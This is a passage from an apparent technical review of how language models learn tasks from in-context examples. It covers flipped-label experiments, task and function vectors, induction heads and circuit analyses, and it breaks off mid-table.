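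The tests covered 16 classification datasets and used GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts got longer. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model already scored about ten points above the guessing baseline. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large models improved steadily as examples were added. At 32 examples, the largest models did better with abstract labels than with random ones. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

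So models have an ability that uses the pairing of inputs with labels and grows with scale. Pan and colleagues note that a model might link the abstract labels back to concepts from its training, and that one could call this an advanced form of recognition. In this report's terms, their "task learning" covers both learning and composition.

Later work suggests that the two abilities also rely on partly separate parts of the model. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) identified attention heads specialised in each. The recognition heads move the model's internal state into a region associated with the task, and the learning heads rotate it within that region towards the correct label.

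### Flipped and unrelated labels

Examples with flipped labels contradict what a model learned about the task in training. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave models 16 examples per class on six two-way classification tasks. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the flip perfectly would score close to zero. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models barely changed their answers, and no GPT-3 model, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell below chance accuracy.

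"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" found a similar pattern when the labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar" instead of being flipped. Small models lost much of their accuracy and large ones lost little. On textual entailment, one of the harder tasks, Google's PaLM scored above chance only at 540 billion parameters. Instruction tuning made PaLM better at using "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. Answers were scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped ones would score below chance. The tuned versions never did, while an untuned one fell to 31%.

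Wei and colleagues concluded that small models do not change their predictions when they see flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues dispute this because they found that smaller models also shift towards the flipped answers. In their tests, many models predicted flipped labels better than chance but were less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap levelled off before the prompt was full. Kossen and colleagues inferred that examples cannot overcome the lasting effect of the label meanings learned in training. Telling the model about the flip helped at first but not in the end. The models learned the labels A and B more slowly than the usual labels but faster than flipped ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for which class.

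The order of the examples mattered too. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, in blocks. The models' predictions favoured whichever block came last, whereas an idealised learner would have weighted the two equally.

The plateau may be partly due to how few examples fit into these models' prompts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a model that eventually flipped its labels on financial news, although it needed substantially more examples to do this than to adopt a persona.

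### What newer models do

The models in these early studies date from 2019 to 2023. More recent tests agree that labels matter but disagree about flipping them.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. With eight examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly when the labels were right and 47.4% when they were flipped. Krishna Kumar takes this as proof that small models cannot override the meaning of labels, and cites a "semantic override rate" of zero. But that rate can only be zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. The accuracy figures show that the flipped examples moved the model about halfway towards the flipped labels. On the sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered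 it by more than 40, so more flipped examples might have lowered it further.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, report the opposite conclusion for models of about 1 billion parameters, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and several that are not pure transformers. They reused 16 of Min and colleagues' datasets but, unlike that team, found that scores varied considerably with the share of correct labels. When a quarter or fewer of the labels were correct, adding examples lowered scores. They also state that all their models learned flipped labels.

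Their evidence for this is a gain over the score without examples. But a model that classifies reviews well starts with a low score against flipped labels, so its score rises even if it only becomes unsure. For example, Krishna Kumar's Llama model classified 90.4% of reviews correctly without examples, so it agreed with the flipped labels on about 10%. With eight flipped examples it agreed on 52.6%, which is a gain of about 43 points but still roughly chance. The two papers may be describing much the same behaviour.

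In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) removed the mapping between inputs and labels. The prompts contained short descriptions of dogs and cats, such as "barks, fetches sticks", labelled with five nonsense words in shuffled order. Four models gave these five words between 42% and 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. If the descriptions alone could activate a stored program for naming animals, "dog" should have been a likely answer. The labels in the prompt therefore restrict which words the model will use as answers, as well as indicating the task.

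Liu also tried random labels on a four-way version of the task, where guessing scores 25%. Three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters scored 45% to 73% with random labels and 78% to 92% with correct ones. They still recognised the task, but their accuracy fell far more than that of the models in Min and colleagues' study.

When all eight examples had the same label, such as "cat", the models almost always gave that label to dogs as well. This is consistent with learning from the examples, since "always answer cat" fits all of them. But Liu found that the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B favoured the right answer nearly every time, and that later layers replaced it. The model seems to have classified the input as usual and then discarded the result, which its accuracy of zero does not reveal.

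Correctly labelled examples can also lower accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, edited film reviews to reverse their meaning and updated the labels to match. For example, "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is labelled negative. Swapping such reviews into a prompt of 32 examples lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews across several model families, sometimes below the score without examples. This happened even though an instruction next to each example named the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models came to treat reversal as part of the rule. If so, the examples shape how the model judges sentiment as well as selecting that task.

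Krishna Kumar, Wang and colleagues, and Liu tested models with at most 12 billion parameters, so their results don't show how the largest current models respond to flipped labels.

### A separate test for each account

Li and colleagues found that more examples helped LLaMA2-70B when the labels were arbitrary but not when the reviews were nonsense. With arbitrary labels, the model started near chance but improved quickly, and on film reviews and news topics it eventually matched its score with ordinary labels. The 7-billion-parameter version was also well above chance with 32 examples.

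Another test of the learning account addressed a specific proposal, that transformers fit a linear regression to their examples by something like gradient descent. The task was only to rename labels. The prompt contained pairs such as "negative → bar", always including the pair needed for the query. Linear regression on the model's own word vectors solved this almost perfectly, but LLaMA2-70B averaged about 93% on the smaller label sets and only 60% on DBPedia, which has many more classes.

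That gap is evidence against this one procedure. Li and colleagues also point out that different renamings were hard for LLaMA2 and for regression on DBPedia. This adds little evidence, because regression averaged 99.9% and had almost no failures to compare.

For composition, they predicted that a renaming that is easy for the model to learn on its own would also be easy as the last step of a longer task. Across 500 random renamings, the correlation between the scores on the two tasks was between 0.32 and 0.42, depending on the dataset, so the ease of the renaming accounts for roughly 10% to 18% of the variation in scores on the longer task. This result is also consistent with a learning account, since some label words may be hard for any mechanism to produce.

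Tests that rename labels in familiar ways give better support. On DBPedia, LLaMA2-70B scored 95.8% when each label was replaced with a synonym, 84.5% with an antonym and 59.8% with a random word. Li and colleagues then chained synonyms together. After several steps, "positive" can become "tang" and "negative" can become "or", so a mapping that looks arbitrary can consist of steps the model knows. Scores fell as the chains got longer. Composition predicts this drop, but words further apart are also less familiar as pairs, and the experiment doesn't show that the model goes through the intermediate steps. All of these results come from one model family.

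When "positive" and "negative" are swapped in the examples, a model that follows the flipped labels may classify the review and then run a stored "invert the answer" program, without learning anything new. Models can already produce opposites. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, a model with half a billion parameters did so from examples in its prompt. If the inversion program were easy to call up, flipped labels should be easier than A and B, but Kossen and colleagues found them harder. Perhaps this is because the usual answer competes with the inverted one, which doesn't happen with A and B.

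### Which parts of a rule a model recovers

A correct answer does not show whether the model has worked out the rule behind the examples. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) had models answer queries and, separately, state the rule. Each input listed seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. A rule might require attribute 2 to be high and attribute 5 to be low or medium. Some rules joined their conditions with "and", some with "or", and some required a minimum number of them to hold. Liu and colleagues wrote 48 rules and gave 100 or 200 labelled examples of each, enough to exclude every other rule of the permitted form. They tested four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B.

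The models answered between 67% and 83% of queries correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The rules they stated were less accurate, at 50% to 63%. No model named exactly the right set of attributes. They tended to list nearly all the attributes, 6.6 to 7.5 on average, although a rule used at most four, and to allow too many levels for each. On a shared set of queries, the stated rules gave the wrong answer to about a third of those the models had answered correctly.

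A model may have the rule but be unable to state it, or it may never form the rule and answer in some rougher way, such as by comparing the query with similar examples. The direct answers give some support to the second explanation, because a model that applied the exact rule should have got nearly all the queries right.

Liu and colleagues then gave the models parts of the rule as hints, to find out what was missing. When the hint named only the relevant attributes, the models recovered 19% to 84% of the "and" rules, depending on the model, and none of the others. Adding the permitted levels raised recovery to at least 81% for both "and" and "or" rules, but the prompt then contained the entire rule, so the models only had to repeat it. When the hint included one wrong level for each attribute, recovery fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule type, and was already zero in the twelfth.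 The examples contained enough information to reveal the mistake, but the models often failed to use them to correct it.

Models can learn to state such rules. After fine-tuning only on this task, Qwen2.5-7B correctly stated 96% of new "at least this many" rules, up from none, and did about as well on "and" and "or" rules, which the training had left out. But its accuracy when asked directly for a label fell from 64% to chance. Training on both tasks together gave 97% accuracy in stating rules and 98% in giving labels. The model trained only on stating rules could therefore infer a rule from examples and state it correctly but fail to apply it when asked for a label.

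## How examples are turned into an internal task signal

The fine-tuned Qwen model could state a rule but not apply it, which suggests that inferring a task and executing it are separate steps. If so, some internal signal must carry the result of the first step to the second. In October 2023, two groups independently published ways to take such a signal from one prompt and put it into another.

### Copying one activation

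Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They proposed that a model first turns the demonstrations *S* into a vector *θ* and then uses *θ* to process the query *x*:

*T*([*S*, *x*]) = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *θ* = *A*(*S*).

*T* is the ordinary model, *A* is its first *L* layers, and *f* is the remaining layers. In a normal run, the roles of *A* and *f* overlap because the early layers can read the query and the later layers can still read the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues separated them by running the model twice. In the first run, the prompt contained the demonstrations and a dummy query, "Plum →", and they saved the residual stream at the last arrow after layer *L*. In the second, the prompt was only "Corn →", and they replaced the arrow's activation at layer *L* with the saved one.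 If the model answers "Yellow", the saved vector must have supplied the task, since the second prompt had no demonstrations and the first did not contain "Corn".

They tried this on seven LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The 18 tasks all had one-token answers and included translating words, changing verb forms and naming capitals. In every model, the transfer worked best at an intermediate layer. On average, the procedure kept 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with demonstrations in the prompt. With neither demonstrations nor the transfer, their accuracy was only 10–20%.

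The averages combine tasks with very different results. LLaMA-13B named 17% of capitals correctly from the query alone, 84% with the vector and 86% with demonstrations. For English-to-Spanish translation, Pythia 2.8B scored 26% with the vector and 76% with demonstrations. Some tasks hardly needed a signal. For example, LLaMA-7B returned the first item of a list 87% of the time from the query alone.

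Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt whose demonstrations showed another. When the demonstrations paired verbs with their past tense and the vector came from prompts about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations paired each letter with the next one and the vector was for converting letters to uppercase, the model gave the uppercase letter 77% of the time. The vector mostly determined the output, even though the later layers could still attend to the demonstrations.

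Converting a vector directly into words sometimes reveals the task, but a vector can work even when the words don't reveal it. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA-13B, the top 20 words included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. The corresponding vector in Pythia 12B gave only fragments such as "in", "and" and "m", yet it still produced 68% accuracy.

### Summing the outputs of selected heads

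The activation that Hendel and colleagues copied contains everything the model has computed at the arrow. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring in the task information. For each task *t*, they averaged a head's output at the last token over many prompts that the model answered correctly. They then shuffled the labels in other prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output on these prompts with its average, *ā*_t. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer *y*:

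*f*(*p̃* | *a* := *ā*_t)[*y*] − *f*(*p̃*)[*y*],

where *p̃* is the shuffled prompt. They averaged the scores over tasks, picked the set *H* of highest-scoring heads, and added up their average outputs:

*v*_t = Σ_{a∈H} *ā*_t.

This sum is the function vector for the task. Every task uses the same heads, so only their outputs differ between tasks. Ten of GPT-J's 448 heads were enough. For Llama 2 70B, Todd and colleagues used 100 of 5,120. The selected GPT-J heads attended mostly to the answers in the demonstrations.

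The researchers tested a function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. They built more than 40 tasks, and the table gives average accuracy on six of them: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector |
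|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries the model could answer with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of that performance the vector recovers. The vector worked better in shuffled prompts, which still show the format and possible answers. Choosing heads also mattered. When Todd and colleagues instead added GPT-J's average activation for the whole layer, accuracy without examples rose only to 9.5%.

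Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'The word "x", means', where x stands for a word, GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. With the French vector, it continued 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

A function vector makes certain output words more likely, such as the names of cities, and this explains a good part of its effect on capitals but almost none of its effect on antonyms. Todd and colleagues tested this by constructing substitute vectors that favoured the same words as the real vector when translated directly into vocabulary. A substitute matched to the top 100 words scored 58.1% on capitals, against 83.2% for the real vector, and 4.8% on antonyms, against 48.2%.

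### From single examples to one vector

Both methods extract a finished signal but don't show how the model assembles it from the separate examples. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced this assembly in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They treated each input, answer and separator in the prompt as a position, and the flow of information from one position to another as a connection. To cut a connection, they replaced the information one position received from another with activations from a prompt made of random words.

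The simplest circuit considered handles each example separately. Information flows from "France" to "Paris", from "Japan" to "Tokyo", and from all the answers and the query to the final separator. With all other connections cut, this circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, capitalisation and capital cities. Adding connections between examples, mostly from each input or answer to the next, brought accuracy with ten examples to at least 90% of the full model's. These connections mainly carry information about what kind of word to expect. For capital cities, accuracy fell if the earlier answers were not cities, but hardly changed if they were the wrong cities.

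Bakalova and colleagues then examined the information that the answers pass to the final separator. Replacing it with information from other correct examples of the task made no difference. Replacing it with information from mismatched pairs, such as France with London, ruined performance on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy. The signal for that task depends on the kinds of words in the examples and not on how they are paired, which would explain why random labels sometimes reduce accuracy only slightly.

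These contributions roughly add up, as the weighted sums in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* showed. To isolate one example's contribution *v*_i, the researchers blocked the final token from attending to anything except that example and the query. In the resulting approximation,

*v* ≈ Σ_i *w*_i*v*_i

the sums had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vectors *v* and accounted for at least 87.5% of their variance. According to the slides for *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, inserting the sums into prompts without examples gave at least 97% of the accuracy that the real vectors gave. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes a similar idea as a conjecture: a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it.

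An example's attention weight can depend on how ambiguous it is, as well as on its position. In a task of converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, the pair 中 → 中 is ambiguous because it also fits copying, while 国 → 國 is not. In five-example prompts of this kind, with attention between examples blocked, one model's function-vector heads gave the two unambiguous examples 21% and 23% of their attention and the others 12–15% each. On ordinary tasks, the heads mostly gave more attention to recent examples.

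The heads' preference for unambiguous pairs was stronger when the examples could attend to one another. In prompts with ten verbs and their past tenses, the three unambiguous pairs received 32% of the heads' attention when the examples were isolated from one another and 61% when they were not. A Bayesian learner choosing only between copying and forming the past tense would ignore a pair like "put → put", because both tasks predict it equally well. The heads are closer to this ideal when the examples are not isolated, but they still give such pairs some attention.

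Bakalova and colleagues found that this exchange between examples can determine the answer. When seven of ten verbs had identical present and past forms, Gemma-2 2B was still 95% accurate, but the circuit that handles examples separately fell to 56%, mostly because it copied the query. Accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced the activations that the final separator received from the unambiguous examples with activations from prompts containing no ambiguous verbs. A pair such as "buy → bought" apparently has to be processed alongside the ambiguous pairs to outweigh them.

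### Separating routing from content

Information from other examples could improve the function vector by improving either an attention head's routing or the content it copies. Routing depends on queries and keys: the head sets how much it attends to each position by comparing a query vector at the reading position with a key vector at the position it might read. The content depends on the value vectors at the positions it reads.

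To separate the two, the researchers behind *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* recorded all these vectors in a normal run and in a run with the examples isolated, then mixed them. Let *F*(*r*, *c*) be the accuracy that the resulting function vector produces, where *r* is 1 if the routing comes from the normal run and 0 if it comes from the isolated run, and *c* does the same for content. The improvement due to routing is its average effect with each kind of content:

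*φ*_routing = ½[*F*(1,0) − *F*(0,0)] + ½[*F*(1,1) − *F*(0,1)].

The formula for content swaps the roles of routing and content, and the two shares add up to the total improvement, *F*(1,1) − *F*(0,0). Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy is 30% when routing and content both come from the isolated run, 45% with only normal routing, 35% with only normal content, and 55% with both normal. Routing then accounts for ½(15 + 20) = 17.5 points of the 25-point improvement, and content for the other 7.5.

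In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models they tested, routing usually contributed more than content and helped more consistently. Changes in content helped in some cases and hurt in others. This may also explain Bakalova and colleagues' result with ambiguous verbs. The clear examples may stand out because of a change in the keys, but their experiment replaced keys and values together, so it could not show which mattered.

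On most ambiguous tasks, the examples influence the routing more than the word to be transformed does. In one experiment, function vectors from intact prompts gave 52% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 19% when the final token's query vector came from a prompt with unrelated examples, but only to 39% when that vector came from a prompt with a different word to transform. On ambiguous capitalisation tasks, the word had more influence than the examples.

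### Function-vector heads and induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had earlier argued that a simpler component, the induction head, could be the main source of in-context learning. An induction head finds a previous occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

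To find induction heads, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. They scored function-vector heads much as Todd and colleagues had. The top 2% of heads on the two scores did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But the scores were correlated, and heads in each group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

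Because of this correlation, removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that contribute to function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and removed function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced it considerably more, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

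The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads because their score measures how much a head helps with few-shot tasks, while the induction score only measures where a head attends. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by using 26 tasks to choose the heads and 19 others to test the effect of removing them.

Much of the conflict with earlier work comes from different definitions of in-context learning. The 2022 study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

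The two kinds of head are also linked during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, but no head made the reverse change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. They also found that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still seriously harmed performance, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that these heads simply combine induction with something else.

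Some heads that respond to the examples make the model less accurate. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule. Among the heads most sensitive to the labels, some supported the right answer ("writers") and others worked against it ("cancellers"). Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model, removing either group alone substantially shifted the average preference for the right label, but removing both left it unchanged. A group of heads can therefore seem unimportant because their effects cancel out.

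The models in this experiment were poor at the task. On one set of rules, the smallest chose the correct label from two options 54.6% of the time. The cancellers may therefore be less typical of tasks that a model does well. Their role also depended on the task, since one group of cancellers supported correct answers when Wang tested it on antonyms.

### Features that detect a task and features that start it

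Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used sparse autoencoders to break task vectors in Gemma-1 2B into recognisable features. Feeding a task vector directly into the autoencoder gave more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant. They therefore adjusted the mixture of features to improve the model's answers when the mixture was added to prompts without examples, while penalising the use of many features. This removed about 70% of the features with little or no loss of effect.

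Many of the remaining features respond just before the model carries out a task. In prompts with examples, 89.8% of the total activation of these task-executing features fell on the arrows. They also respond in ordinary text. For example, one for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite word. The features' effect on the model's answers is expected, because the procedure selected them for it. It did not select them for their behaviour in ordinary text, so that behaviour is good evidence that the examples activate features the model already uses elsewhere.

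A second group, the task-detecting features, responds to evidence that a task has just been completed. Almost all of their activation (96.8%) fell on the answers in the examples. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detecting features' directions while holding attention patterns fixed, the matching executing features became much less active. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for producing the "-ing" form of a verb.

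These features are only part of the mechanism. Circuits of 500 nodes, where each node is a feature at one type of token, had an average faithfulness of 0.6. On this scale, 0 matches the model with every node removed and 1 matches the full model. The search also left out the first ten of the model's 18 layers.

### A name or a description

The transfer experiments show that a single vector can carry enough information about a task to make a model perform it in a new prompt. The vector could identify a stored program, or it could encode a rule that the model has worked out from the examples.

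Todd and colleagues lean towards treating the function vector as a name for a stored behaviour. They compare it to a function reference in programming, which calls the code that performs a calculation. This comparison fits the task of naming capital cities well, because the capitals are stored in the weights. Hendel and colleagues instead describe the task vector as a parameter, like the slope of a line. A parameter can also specify a rule that the model has never used.

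Some results suggest that the signal has parts, which a mere name would not need. In Gemma-1, several translation tasks shared an executing feature, and the language seemed to have a separate one. Todd and colleagues combined vectors for three tasks on lists to produce a fourth:

last item's capital = copy last item + first item's capital − copy first item.

With this sum, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country in a list 60% of the time, compared with 32% with ten demonstrations and 15% with a vector extracted from them. When the same arithmetic was applied to translating the last word into French, GPT-J succeeded only 6% of the time. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that in structured families of tasks, the task information lies in a few dimensions that correspond to how the tasks vary. Such a signal could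 select combinations of stored abilities, as the composition account requires.

None of the tasks in the two original studies is clearly new to the model. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) comes closer to testing a new task by using patterns of arbitrary words. With no examples, a function vector raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, provided that later retrieval heads were intact. But the rule was to repeat the first word, and the model could already have a stored program for that.

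Arbitrary labels are a better test. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". Each label token stores the label together with the class of the sentence before it, and the models do not seem to compress the pairing into one vector before they process the new sentence. About 90 heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B then compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the matching labels.

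Gao and Gao swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reverses the right answer. Transferring only the value vectors at the label tokens, in nine of Qwen3-4B's upper layers, reproduced 86% of the effect. When they replaced one sentence with a sentence of the opposite class and kept its label, most of the effect passed through the keys. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class made almost no difference.

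The matching step contrasts with Bakalova and colleagues' finding that exchanging keys or queries between valid prompts hardly affected accuracy in their five tasks. The tasks probably explain the difference. Knowing another country's capital doesn't help a model find Peru's, so attending more to examples that resemble the query would not help. In classification prompts, however, the right label for a new sentence already appears next to sentences of the same class. The weights let the model classify the sentence and look up its label, but the link between "foo" and pleasant sentences exists only in the activations.

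## What the task signal does in later layers, and where it falls short

A vector that makes a model answer "Lima" to a bare "Peru →" could work in two ways. It might make the names of all capitals more likely, with "Peru" in the prompt making Lima the most likely of them. Or it might start a computation in later layers that looks up the capital of whatever country the prompt names. Only the lookup would count as running a stored program. Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors trigger computations of this kind.

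### More than a list of likely words

The substitute vectors described earlier, which matched only the real vector's top 100 words, hardly worked for antonyms. Todd and colleagues also built substitutes that matched the scores of all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. These reached 39.6% on antonyms, against 48.2% for the real vector. The 100-word version is the better test of whether word scores explain the effect, because matching 50,000 scores nearly determines a vector of a few thousand numbers, so the fuller match comes close to rebuilding the original vector.

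Antonyms also rule out the idea that the vector is a fixed offset from one word to another. Suppose that adding *v* to the model's code for "big" gave its code for "small". Antonyms work both ways, so adding *v* to "small" would have to give "big":

big + *v* = small, and small + *v* = big.

Together these give 2*v* = 0, so *v* is zero and the two words have the same code. The same argument applies to any task that maps items in a cycle. For "name the next day of the week", seven additions lead back to the start, so 7*v* = 0. Yet one fixed function vector makes GPT-J produce antonyms about half the time, so its effect in the later layers must depend on the word in the prompt.

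Function vectors work best when added in early and middle layers, and have almost no effect in the last ones. Todd and colleagues reason that a vector acting directly on the output words should work equally well near the end, and conclude that function vectors trigger nonlinear computations in the middle layers. The drop does show that those layers do something necessary, but they could simply be rotating the vector into a more effective direction. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this for task vectors that were trained directly. Later layers mostly rotated vectors added early towards directions that favour the relevant labels, and mostly changed the size of vectors added late. A purely linear effect of this kind adds the same scores to the same words for every query. That may be enough to make a model answer "positive" or "negative",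 but it cannot produce antonyms.

### A circuit that is in place before the model does well

Wessel used a task whose answer can be almost any word, so a fixed vector cannot make the answer likely in advance. Each example is a three-word pattern in which the third word repeats either the first (the ABA rule, as in "lamp^river^lamp") or the second (ABB). The words differ between examples, and the last pattern omits its third word, which is the answer.

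*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage circuit for this task. At the third word of each example, abstraction heads encode the word's role in the pattern, such as "same as the first". At the end of the prompt, induction heads use these roles to predict the role of the missing word. They are distinct from ordinary induction heads, which work on words. Retrieval heads then copy the word that fills the predicted role.

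Yang, Campbell and colleagues had mainly studied a large model that was already over 95% accurate. Wessel followed the circuit in smaller models as the number of examples grew from one to ten, patching each head's output between prompts that differed in their rule or their answer. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on the ABA rule rose from 17% to 99%. Largely the same heads remained the most influential at each stage of the circuit, and their effects grew. The strongest induction head's effect on ABB prompts rose about eightfold. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. Qwen3-4B fits this pattern less well, because its strongest induction head had less effect with ten examples than with one.

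Wessel then copied the outputs of the circuit's heads from ten-example prompts into prompts with fewer examples. In Gemma, this raised ABA accuracy from 17% to 88% with one example and from 1% to 56% with none. A prompt without examples has no third word for the abstraction heads to act on, so in that case Wessel copied the outputs of only seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads, out of 208 heads. With the same two-word prompt, the copied outputs led the model to repeat the first word if they came from an ABA prompt and the second word if they came from an ABB prompt.

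These figures probably overstate how much of the rule the patch carried. The ten-example prompt ended with the same two words as the prompt that received the patch, so the outputs copied from its retrieval heads could have contained the answer itself. Wessel therefore also copied the outputs of each group of heads separately, and took the induction heads' outputs from prompts with entirely different words. The table gives ABA accuracy without examples.

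| Model | No patch | Induction heads | Induction heads, different words | Retrieval heads | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.0% | 31.0% | 23.0% | 17.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5% | 35.5% | 38.5% | 48.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 15.5% | 44.0% |

The results with different words are the cleanest evidence that an abstract rule can be transferred, because those prompts did not contain the answer. The effect was clear in Llama and Gemma but absent in Qwen on this rule, although Qwen's accuracy on ABB rose from 2.5% to 26.5%.

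Function vectors avoid the problem too, because averaging over many prompts removes the particular words. Wessel added a function vector to Gemma's residual stream on prompts without examples, then switched off one group of heads at a time.

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Function vector | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, induction heads off | 65.0% | 89.0% |
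| Function vector, retrieval heads off | 13.0% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same size | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The vector can replace the induction heads completely on ABB and partly on ABA, but it cannot replace the retrieval heads. However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get these results. At its original size, ABA accuracy was only 2%. The experiment shows that the circuit can respond to such a signal, but it is weaker evidence that a single signal drives the circuit in ordinary prompts.

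This is still good evidence that the computation is already in the weights. The averaged vector cannot contain the word the model has to repeat, so the model must find it in the prompt. It does so without any examples from which to build a procedure for finding it.

But the computation serves more than one task. Many of the same heads are used for both rules, and the leading induction and retrieval heads in Gemma were also the leading ones on letter puzzles, such as changing "a b c" to "a b d". The weights seem to hold a procedure that takes a rule as input and applies it. This is closer to the general procedure of the learning account than to a library with one entry per task. It is unclear how general the procedure is, because both main rules amount to copying a word from a fixed position, which also helps predict ordinary text.

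### Why one vector can be too little

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues conjecture that a task vector is a blend of the examples. If so, it should act like a single example once inserted. That is a reason to doubt that one vector can start any computation that examples can, even if later layers carry out most of the computation.

They derived the consequences for simplified transformers trained on linear regression. From examples (*x*_i, *y*_i), one layer of such a network predicts *W*′*x* for a new input *x*, where, up to a constant,

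*W*′ = Σ_i *y*_i *x*_iᵀ.

With a single blended example (*x̄*, *ȳ*), this becomes *W*′ = *ȳx̄*ᵀ, a rank-one matrix whose output is always a multiple of *ȳ*.

One example is the task of switching a letter's case, with "a" coded as (1, 0) and "A" as (0, 1). The prompt contains the examples "a → A" and "A → a". If the network keeps them separate, they add up to a matrix that swaps the two coordinates, which solves the task. If it blends them equally, *x̄* and *ȳ* are both (½, ½), and the output is (¼, ¼) for either letter, which favours neither case. An unequal blend doesn't help. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the output is (0.16, 0.64) for "a" and (0.04, 0.16) for "A". Both outputs favour "A", which is right only for the input "a".

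Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can turn *x* into *y* and *y* into *x* only if *y* equals *x* or −*x*. They tested this prediction on Llama-7B by mixing examples of a task with examples of its reverse.

| Task | One way, vector | Reverse, vector | Both ways, vector | Both ways, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
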